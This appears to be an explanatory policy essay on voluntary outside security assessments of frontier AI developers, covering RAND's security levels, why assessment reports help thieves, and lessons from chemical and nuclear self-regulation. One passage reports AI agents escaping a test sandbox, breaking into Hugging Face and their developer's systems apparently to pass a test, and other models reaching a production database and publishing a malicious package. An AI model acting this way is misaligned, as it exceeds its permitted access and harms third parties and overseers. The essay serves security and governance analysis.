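# Voluntary outside security assessments of AI developers, and who holds the reports

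## What a security assessment of an AI developer is, and why its report is sensitive

In a security assessment, outside assessors examine how well an organisation resists theft, sabotage and intrusion. They read documents, interview staff, inspect systems and usually try to break in, then write down the weaknesses they found. Many companies routinely buy such assessments from consultancies. The stakes are higher at a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. A stolen model could help whoever obtains it carry out cyberattacks, and some of the likely thieves are states.

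No law requires a developer to take part in a voluntary assessment. The process is a repeating cycle of five steps: the developer volunteers, the assessors visit, they deliver a report, the developer fixes the problems it lists, and other firms receive the lessons without the developer's name. Nuclear plant operators have worked roughly this way for decades, and several AI developers reached agreements with outside assessors in 2026.

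Suppose a developer volunteers for an assessment in March. It keeps its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on a closely guarded cluster of machines. But eight months earlier, an engineer copied one model's weights to a second storage system to speed up an experiment, and nobody deleted the copy. A service account (a login used by a program) can read that system, and the account's password is in a script that two hundred employees and contractors can open. During the visit, an assessor asks for a list of every place that holds weights, compares it with the network's traffic records, and finds that the list omits the second system. She logs in with the password from the script, reads a small part of the file to prove she has access, and notes that no alarm went off.

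The full report, which contains the complete findings and the evidence for each, identifies the storage system, the account, the script and the missing alarm. As remediation, the developer deletes the copy that week, changes the password and commits to a date for finishing its search for other stray copies. Some months later, other developers receive a sector lesson, which is a finding rewritten so that nobody can tell whose weakness it was. The lesson is to look for leftover copies of weights after every large experiment and to set an alarm on bulk reads by service accounts.

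RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. One is through an additional, less secure copy, which can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

### What there is to protect

RAND, an American research organisation, focused on a model's weights because whoever copies them has the model, with the results of all the expensive training in one file. Reproducing a model from scratch takes computing power, data and know-how; RAND cites training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the file needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and a monitoring system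 can notice a transfer that large.

Unpublished methods offer no such advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. These are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and participants in the study's workshop said a major one could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights can be used at once, whereas a stolen training method improves every later model its new owner trains, provided the owner has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang would probably have to sell the method to someone better equipped.

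Training code and data also matter because an intruder who can alter them can damage a model without stealing anything. RAND acknowledged the importance of both but left them outside its scope. It noted that much training data comes from public sources, so keeping it secret is often less valuable.

Staff accounts have little value in themselves, but an attacker can use them to reach everything else. Experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Participants Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats, such as bribery, as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

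The newest asset is the boundary that contains the developer's own AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether two of its models could chain software flaws into a cyberattack inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* describes how the models found a flaw in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models, apparently to look for clues to passing the test. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), and also broke into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Anthropic then reviewed its test transcripts and found three incidents. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that one Claude model accessed a production database, another published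 a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

This changes what an assessor has to check. In the OpenAI case, the intruder started inside the company's systems, with computing resources the company had given it. An assessment that tested only whether outsiders could break in would have missed it.

### Intrusions by people

The most recent case dates from October 2026. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Outside researchers from a group named Cathedral ran the agents and reported the path to the company. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek, gives Anthropic's account. The researchers saw some sales,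 personnel and IT data, including pay details and internal messages. Anthropic's monitoring had caught part of the activity before the report came in, and the company closed the access the same day. The claim that nobody reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude rests on the company's word.

A case from April 2026 is relevant to assessment reports because it shows how stolen information can help people reach a model. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small circle of partners. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their job access to reach the model, then let others in. The group found the model by guessing its online location from the naming formats of earlier Anthropic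 models, which it knew from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The group used the model but did not take its weights. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of an effect on its internal systems, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report.

Model weights have also leaked irreversibly. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, involving one of the most capable models of its time, and cited press accounts of leaks at Meta and Mistral. There is no public evidence that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model in these cases, but this is only slightly reassuring, because RAND also reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

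### RAND's five security levels

A developer's defences can only be rated against a particular kind of attacker, so RAND's scale pairs each security level with a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark, a list of the measures RAND estimated to be the minimum for that level. The table shows the testing measures in each benchmark. A red team here is a group of specialists who imitate an attacker with the owner's permission.

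| Level | Attacker it should stop | Testing in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Mandatory external reviews; a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Elite outside red team with access to design and code, which also tests insider attacks |
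| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Red team with experience of intelligence agencies; deliberate attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but the definition of SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026, with requirements for data centres that must withstand attacks at that level.

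RAND based the scale on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND describes the benchmarks as a source of information for security teams, not a standard. An assessor can use them to find gaps, but a verdict of "SL4" would depend a good deal on the assessor's own judgement.

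Outside estimates of AI developers' security levels in 2026 are largely guesswork. The speaker in *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on data centre security, says that the labs' position is not public and gives a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay from Attack Surface AI, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. According to the commentary site AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4 as its models grow more capable, which describes a plan, and Anthropic says it has implemented its own "ASL-3" security standard, which does not map neatly onto RAND's scale. In August 2025, the site's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all claimed their security would keep extremists from stealing weights.

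The incidents of 2026 do not show whether SL3 is right, and someone would have to inspect the developer's security from inside to find out. The contractor in the Mythos case is the kind of insider SL3 should stop, but RAND's levels concern theft of the weights, and the group only got to use the model.

### Why a certificate, a bounty or a model test would not do

A test of model behaviour examines what a model will do when a user asks it for help with a weapon, for example. It would not have found the stray copy in the invented example, because where the company stores a copy doesn't change how the model behaves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against judging a whole organisation by one component, and propose audits that cover all the company's practices, with information security as one of four areas of risk. Their audits aim at conclusions that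 customers, investors and governments can rely on, while the voluntary loop aims first at repairs, and this difference affects who needs to read what. Model testing and security also now overlap, since the July escape began as a test of a model's hacking skill.

Compliance audits come closer. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet a set of published criteria. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate shows that an accredited body found such a management system in place. Customers want both because they show that somebody has written the rules down and checks that people follow them. Neither requires the auditor to try to defeat the controls as a capable attacker would. In the example, the auditor would probably read the policy on storing weights and sample some access reviews, but the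 sample would miss the forgotten copy because it isn't in the inventory.

Certification can be stricter than this. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) outline an industry-run scheme with third-party audits, correction plans and the threat of public decertification. They rate the security it would achieve as only medium-low, because the scheme may have to weaken its standards to attract members. They rate self-regulation with some government help, including wider access to government penetration testing, lowest of their four options. These ratings are judgements based on seven case studies and a round of interviews, but they are a reason for caution about any scheme that a developer can decline to join.

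A bug bounty pays strangers for flaws they report. It is cheap and runs continuously, and RAND includes it from SL2 upwards. But bounty hunters see only what the company exposes to them, so they have no way to know that a second storage system exists. Because they are paid per flaw, they also have little reason to work out how a harmless-looking script, an old password and an alarm that fails to go off could together let someone steal a model. An assessor can discover both because the developer gives her access, answers her questions and shows her the traffic records.

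### The more exact the report, the more it is worth to a thief

A cautious version of the finding on the stray copy would say only that control over copies of weights needs improvement. That would not help an intruder, but the storage team would have to repeat the assessor's search before they could fix anything. An exact version would name the system, the account, the script and the alarm that did not sound. An engineer could use it to fix the problem in an afternoon, but an intruder who read it before the fix could skip the slow, easily detected work of finding out where things are.

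The Mythos case suggests that an intruder needs little information. Mercor lost naming formats, not a list of weaknesses, and the formats were enough for a successful guess. A full assessment report holds far more information in one place. RAND's SL4 benchmark accordingly has the developer designate the details of its weight security as sensitive. The benchmark's list of attack routes includes vendors with access to information, which would include an assessor with a copy of the report on a laptop.

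A typical report can remain sensitive even after the developer has made the repairs. Changing a leaked password removes that danger, but the report also describes how the network is laid out, which events are not monitored, and who can approve access to the weights. Those change slowly, and RAND expects some of the measures at its highest security level to take years.

A better objection, that good attackers do not need the report, holds mainly for a company's outer systems. If Cathedral's agent could find a way into Anthropic in under 12 hours, a written description of the same route would have saved it half a day at most. But by Anthropic's account, that route led to meeting notes and job offers, and the model weights were stored elsewhere. Knowledge of a company's inner systems is still hard to get, even as knowledge of the outer ones becomes easier to get, and a thorough assessor will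 have written down a good deal of it.

Making two versions of the report helps only in part. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Redaction removes the names and places that make a finding dangerous, but engineers need those details to make repairs. So an unredacted version has to exist at least until the repairs are complete, and someone has to decide where to keep it and who may read it.

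## Why a developer would volunteer, and why it might refuse

The most direct reason to volunteer is to learn about a weakness before a thief does. In the invented example, the developer might not have found the stray copy of its weights for years without the visit.

The other benefits depend on people outside the company. Customers might prefer a developer that has let assessors in, but a business that rents a model over the internet worries mostly about its own data and loses little if somebody steals the model. Government contracts could be a stronger attraction, because US agencies already require cloud providers to hold a security authorisation and can take it away. That requirement puts limited pressure on AI developers, though, because agencies can get several frontier models through cloud services the government has already approved, as Mitch and colleagues note. The developers can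 therefore sell to the government without applying the full set of controls to the systems on which they build the models.

A developer might also get cheaper insurance. The nearest evidence is in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit of a workplace safety scheme by the US Government Accountability Office. Employers in the scheme reported lower premiums for workers' compensation insurance, but the premiums fell because fewer workers got hurt, and an insurer can count injuries. Thefts of frontier model weights are too rare for an insurer to learn much from counting them, so it would have to trust the assessment itself. Finally, a developer may hope that volunteering now will prevent a legal requirement later.

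A developer might refuse an assessment because it takes up staff time. The engineers who can explain where the weights are stored are often the ones keeping a training run going. Assessors will also see things the company hides from everybody else, including unreleased models and training methods. A serious finding may delay a launch, and Mitch and colleagues warn that companies in a race may treat security as a constraint that slows them down. They cite former employees of AI developers who said this pressure led to a lax approach to security.

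An assessment also leaves a written record, so a company can no longer say after a theft that it didn't know about a weakness described in the report. A regulator or plaintiff's lawyer who gets hold of the report can work out how many months the company knew and did nothing. This gives a company a reason to avoid an assessment, especially if it suspects the findings will be bad.

### A worthwhile visit that the developer declines

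Most of these items have no market price, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a visit and the repairs that follow cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 6%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion. The visit costs $10 million. The developer also expects $50 million of harm from the report, averaged over all the ways it could leak or be used against the company.

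The visit lowers the risk by four percentage points. For the developer, which stands to lose $1 billion, that reduction is worth $40 million. This is less than the visit's $60 million cost, so the developer declines. Everyone's losses together would be $5 billion, so the total benefit would have been $200 million, well above the cost.

| | Weak custody | Better custody |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from the lower risk of theft | $40m | $40m |
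| Cost of the visit | $10m | $10m |
| Expected harm from the report | $50m | $15m |
| Net result for the developer | −$20m | +$15m |

The developer breaks even at $30 million of expected harm, so it joins if better custody of the report cuts that harm to $15 million, even though the visit is no better at finding weaknesses than before. A law that kept the report out of court could also help lower the expected harm to the break-even point.

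Making the visit free would not be enough. The developer would save $10 million but still face $50 million of expected harm from the report, for a gain of $40 million. A government that offers free assessments, as the US government does in some sectors, may therefore be subsidising the smaller part of the cost. Making developers pay for more of the damage to others would work in principle. If the developer had to bear an eighth of the $4 billion in damage to others, its own loss from a theft would be $1.5 billion. The visit would then save it an expected $60 million, enough to break even. The visit would also be worthwhile if the repairs lasted two years, because the lower risk would be worth about $80 million to the developer, which is more than the cost, provided the report did no further harm in the second year.

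The $50 million mixes two kinds of harm. Damages move money from the developer to a plaintiff, but a leaked report that helps a thief costs the public four times as much as it costs the developer. A leak risk that added one percentage point to the yearly chance of theft would account for only $10 million of the developer's $50 million, but would cost others $40 million. If the whole $50 million came from thefts that the report made possible, the report would add five points of risk while the visit removed four, and nobody should want the visit. So the example works only if most of the expected harm comes from lawsuits, regulators and competitors, and an assessment scheme that is careless about leaks could do more harm than good.

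### RAND's comparison of four approaches

In a RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to get AI developers to improve their security, including industry certification and self-regulation. They rated each on how much security it would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and how little it would burden the industry.

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Spares industry |
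|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet standards; government staff inspect and test | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | A developer must pass an outside audit before agencies may use its models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, reviews outside audits and can publicly decertify a member | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
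| Voluntary collaboration | Developers choose their own practices; government offers standards, intelligence and testing | Low | Low | High |

The proposed mandate would set its strictest requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers would have to report security incidents within 72 hours, submit to government penetration tests and fix critical failures within about 30 days. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and increase with every day of delay.

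They rate voluntary collaboration low on security because it would improve only selected areas, and only at companies that chose to take part. They rate it low on compliance because it relies on market forces, which they doubt are strong enough. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public, as in the worked example, and a company that thinks its rivals are skimping on security has a reason to skimp as well.

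A scheme of confidential visits only partly matches the certification option in the table. It uses an outside assessor but issues no public certificate that could be withdrawn, and in that respect it is closer to voluntary collaboration. Some of the evidence in the RAND comparison favours visits because it shows failures of self-assessment, which an outside visit can remedy. When the US health department began to audit healthcare organisations that had until then mostly assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. A 2019 audit of defence contractors, who had vouched for their own compliance, found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of known software flaws.

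The electricity grid's history weakens the case for voluntary schemes. For years an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, ran voluntary standards that some utilities did not fully follow. The body itself asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

The ratings still rest on limited evidence. The team interviewed 17 people between January and March 2025, few of whom were current employees of AI developers. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. Most importantly, there was little public data on how secure companies became under existing regimes, so the team could not say which type of regime produces the best security. The table ranks the approaches by how much leverage each would have over developers, which is a reasonable guide to results, though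 nobody has measured them.

### Who joins, and whether joining changes anything

A company free-rides when it enjoys the benefits of a joint effort without contributing. In self-regulation, the main shared benefit is the industry's reputation. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining it. Security visits would create another shared benefit. If sector lessons go to every developer, a company can refuse a visit, read what the assessors found elsewhere and have no report of its own to protect.

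Companies that volunteer select themselves, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample of the industry. Weak companies may join because membership makes them look respectable, or strong ones may join because they expect to pass. Researchers can therefore learn little about what the scheme achieves by comparing members with non-members unless they correct for who joined.

The best-known attempt to do this concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the main trade association of the US chemical industry created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry in polls fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no emissions targets. Each company assessed its own progress once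 a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when two business scholars, King and Lenox, examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

They used the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry branch, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants.

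Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members. Firms that were bigger, better known or more dependent on chemicals were also more likely to be members, and they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. In King and Lenox's simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each firm with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, and King and Lenox warn against concluding that membership made firms worse. They are more confident that membership did not make firms improve faster.

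The figures can be read in other ways. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period, and non-members cut theirs faster after 1990 while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study covers only toxic emissions, while the codes also covered areas such as emergency planning and transport.

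The most important difference for AI developers is that no outsider checked the members of Responsible Care. King and Lenox describe membership without checks as a possible "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad firms look alike. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

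The Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did have outside checks. Since 1982 OSHA has recognised worksites with good safety systems and injury rates below their industry's average. A team of three to five OSHA staff, sometimes joined by trained volunteers from other member sites, inspects each applicant for about four days. Sites that pass are exempt from routine inspections. Selection works in the opposite direction from Responsible Care, because a low injury rate is a condition of entry. OSHA officials told GAO that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages, but admitting only sites with low rates would produce a similar gap even if the programs prevented no injuries.

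GAO found that the scheme admitted sites much more readily than it removed them. Membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, while OSHA's national office set its regions yearly targets for new members. Workers died at 30 of the sites between January 2003 and August 2008. Five of these sites withdrew, OSHA put five on a year's probation, and three were still under investigation. The other 17 kept their membership status, including one with three separate fatal accidents and another where inspectors had found seven serious violations related to a death.

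The injury figures were also unreliable. GAO checked a sample of members and found that 35% of those it had data for had reported a different rate from the one OSHA's reviewers found on site. One site reported zero when the true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the scheme's requirements to press workers not to report injuries. Such pressure is predictable when a reward depends on a low number. A public badge for AI developers with few findings would give them a similar reason to steer assessors away from problems. A confidential report with no badge would remove that reason, but it would also make joining much less attractive.

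GAO could not say whether the scheme made workplaces safer. OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside it, and only 34% of members fully answered a survey it commissioned. However, EHS Today's *VPPPA supports GAO recommendations for VPP* quotes an earlier GAO report, from 2004, in which employers and employees at nine worksites said that OSHA's voluntary programmes had reduced injuries. OSHA ordered changes within months of the criticism, in a memorandum from Barab to its regional administrators, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009).

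### When chemical-site inspections became optional

The United States has also replaced compulsory security inspections with voluntary ones, though by accident. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which covered sites holding dangerous amounts of certain chemicals. Each site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors from what is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) checked it. Each site also had to have the government screen people with access to the chemicals against a terrorist watchlist.

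The law behind the programme needed renewal in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage before the Senate's summer break, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The programme lapsed on 28 July. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes CISA's notice that the rules no longer bound about 3,300 high-risk sites. Roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs and turned to the ChemLock programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. CISA describes ChemLock as completely voluntary and free, and any site with dangerous chemicals can ask for a visit.

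An HSToday article written from CISA's point of view estimates that hundreds of security gaps went unnoticed in the months after CFATS lapsed. Under CFATS, inspectors had visited about 160 sites a month and found gaps at more than a third of them, or over 50 a month. The estimate is a projection by an agency that wanted its powers back, and it assumes that few companies found the gaps themselves. To judge ChemLock properly, one would need to know how many of the 3,300 sites asked for a visit, and whether the sites with the most gaps were among them.

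Many in the industry wanted the compulsory programme to continue. A trade association of speciality chemical makers urged senators to renew it. One likely reason is that companies that had already paid for guards and fences wanted their competitors to pay too. Companies also lost a service they could not buy elsewhere, since only the government can check names against its watchlist.

The gap remained in 2026. In a new report, GAO recommended that CISA offer companies a voluntary way to have staff checked for terrorist ties, but the Department of Homeland Security did not agree. In May, CISA was still exploring whether other legal powers would let it fill the gap, according to Legis1, a news service covering Congress. ChemLock's funding was also uncertain. In January, Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, predicted that some funding for chemical security would survive,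 but expressed only hope that ChemLock would get part of it.

The compulsory programme had its own faults. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the department had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and some companies said the standards no longer applied to them. Rules for AI developers would miss a lot if they went even two years without an update. Compulsory filing also put many sites' security details in one place, and an intruder broke into CISA's online system for these filings in January 2024.

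### Whether a credible threat solves the problem

Supporters of voluntary schemes reply, reasonably, that these schemes work when refusing has consequences. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He adds that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

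A threat of regulation usually applies to a whole industry, though, which weakens its effect on any one firm. Suppose a mandate would cost $100 million to the developer that would lose $20 million by joining. The threat changes its decision only if its refusal makes the mandate at least 20 percentage points more likely. In an industry of 1,500 firms, no ordinary member has that much influence. Responsible Care began because the industry feared what an angry public might demand, yet its members improved no faster than other firms.

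The threat of legislation is more useful because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If all but one accept visits, the last one's refusal could well decide whether a legislature acts. Mitch and colleagues also see the small number of firms as an advantage for oversight. But developers have to believe the threat, and the history of CFATS is discouraging because one senator blocked the quick renewal of a programme that almost the entire House supported.

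Exclusion is more promising because it penalises the company that refuses. If a government bought models only from assessed developers, and its contracts brought this developer more than $20 million a year in profit, the developer would join. But the government has to be willing to go without models from developers that refuse. When the US authorisation process for cloud services became slow, some agencies used unauthorised services. An agency that badly wanted the most capable model would be tempted to do the same. The developer also has to want the business. Mitch and colleagues note that firms which don't rely on government contracts can avoid the rules for handling classified information by giving up that work.

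A threat that makes every developer join would not make them all try hard. Those that join under pressure have an incentive to offer the assessor a narrow scope and a well-prepared tour. Preventing that requires someone willing to punish poor performance, which the people who run voluntary schemes seem to find difficult. The chemical association expelled nobody, and OSHA let most sites with fatal accidents stay in its program. When operators expel a member, they lose access to a company with serious problems and have to admit publicly that they once let it in.

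Confidentiality makes the problem harder. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders", who know how a company is performing and have no stake in protecting it. Under a confidential assessment, the assessor knows what is wrong but has promised not to tell the customers and regulators who could apply pressure. Giving the regulator the full report would solve that, but it would also increase the harm the developer expects from having a report. If the threat makes joining worth $20 million more and the regulator's access adds $20 million to the expected harm, the developer has no more reason to join than before. An attestation, a short signed statement of the assessment's conclusions without the details, might give the regulator enough to act on with less harm to the developer. Whether it would be enough depends on how much the regulator trusts the assessor.

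King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose own inspection body has a much better reputation. They point out that the inspection body had fewer companies to oversee, that regulation limited competition between them, and that a government regulator with the power to punish backed it. There are even fewer AI developers, but they compete fiercely. In the United States no regulator has comparable powers over their security, and the White House Accord that several of them signed in September 2026 has no legal force.

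## How the nuclear industry inspects its own plants

The nuclear inspection body that King and Lenox contrasted with Responsible Care is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. No law requires a utility to join, but every organisation licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged from the start. INPO has 22 members, according to its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The Commission is the federal regulator and inspects the same plants with the force of law.

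Members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each one has, pay for most of INPO's yearly budget of about $110 million. That averages $5 million a member. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and chief executives of member utilities, so executives of the companies INPO inspects also govern it. A council of outsiders advises INPO.

### What the evaluators do

INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating between larger and smaller visits. It sends 18 to 25 specialists on the larger visits, and they follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart formed after the Chernobyl accident. The smaller visits start with a core team of four, which INPO adjusts based on the plant's performance. Some evaluators are permanent INPO staff, and others are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. Working staff from other plants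 also join for single visits, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them in 2025.

The evaluators compare the plant with written standards that INPO develops with the industry and that often go beyond federal rules. Much of their work is watching staff during maintenance jobs, fire drills, refuelling shutdowns and simulated control-room emergencies. Bradshaw (2021), a union official, described a two-week visit in which 20 evaluators followed jobs from every group on the site. At the end, they told the plant it had five strengths and two "areas for improvement", and the final report was due a month or two later.

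INPO has also tried a way of checking findings before they become final. At the Prairie Island plant, the whole team spent a week on site and a week in Atlanta starting the report, then a smaller group returned to validate what the team had written, according to Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019). A return trip lets the plant correct anything an evaluator misunderstood.

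Each visit ends with a meeting where the utility's chief executive hears the results. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Evaluators often add impressions they can't yet prove, so the company can look into a problem before it affects the plant's performance.

INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that an area for improvement is a formal description of a gap and its causes. The plant must act on it, and INPO checks whether the action worked. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants between visits. Each monitoring leader follows the data of about six plants and sends the plants' managers a summary twice a quarter. A plant in decline gets more attention and may end up with a recovery plan, while strong plants are mostly left alone. Place said just under 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention.

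### Why a private rating has force

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies heavily on peer pressure among chief executives. In 2010 Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reported that the executives had to attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with weak plants answered to their peers. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called INPO "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation he was involved with.

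These executives have good reason to care about each other's plants, because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. Rees named his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this dependence. He called the arrangement "communitarian regulation" and judged it a surprising success.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. Utilities that belong to a collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer. NEIL looks for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant, and the results also influence premiums. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to respond. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) noted that INPO had never needed to do so, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

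NEIL's example makes insurance look more promising for AI developers, because inspections can help an insurer judge risk even where accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics. But NEIL has decades of reports from one inspection body, and its members share an interest in keeping careless operators out. An insurer of AI developers would have to start without such reports or that shared interest.

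The NRC backs INPO's inspections with its power to shut a plant. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks having to deal with the NRC later, on worse terms.

The industry's record improved under this system. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every utility belongs, so there are no non-members to compare with, and utilities had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running anyway. The figures also measure reliability, which is only weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

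### Who reads the reports, and how lessons travel

Members may not share INPO's evaluation reports with outsiders, and they try to keep them out of lawsuits. A long court case tested whether the public could obtain reports held by the NRC. INPO keeps the reports secret because it believes plant staff will speak frankly only if they trust evaluators to keep what they say private.

The regulator, the NRC, gets limited access. In 2007 INPO encouraged plants to let NRC staff read the results at the plant or the utility's offices. NRC employees can also watch an evaluation if the utility agrees. NEIL's staff read their copies at INPO's office. Both arrangements let people read a report without taking a copy away. Ratings still spread, as when Bradshaw told his union's members that their plant was rated 2.

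The industry shares lessons from accidents and near misses through a separate system. A plant that has a problem records it in a database that all members can read, within six working days for the most urgent events and 90 days for ordinary ones. INPO looks for events that could happen at other plants and writes them up at one of four levels. Reports at the upper two levels contain recommendations that every member must act on, while the rest are for information only. Evaluators check on their next visit whether the plant has acted on the recommendations.

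INPO keeps the details of each plant's evaluation private, but it sometimes names the plant where an event happened. Its 2002 report on the damage at Davis-Besse named the plant in the title. Members accept this because they belong to the same organization and an accident at any plant would hurt them all. The sector lessons proposed for AI developers would leave out the developer's name, but readers could guess it more easily because there are only a few firms.

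### Peach Bottom: right about the cause, ignored for years

The best-documented case of INPO pressuring a member concerns the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The main record is a letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate. A senior executive at Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 evaluators found that performance was declining and told the company's two top executives at the exit meeting. INPO held the next evaluation early, in December 1985. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO rated the plant 5. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to complain about an incident in which operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. The company had not trained them on similar events at other plants. When evaluators returned that October, they found some improvement and changed the rating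 from 5 to 4.

Less than six months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In interviews with the company, staff said that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had also played video games and had rubber-band fights.

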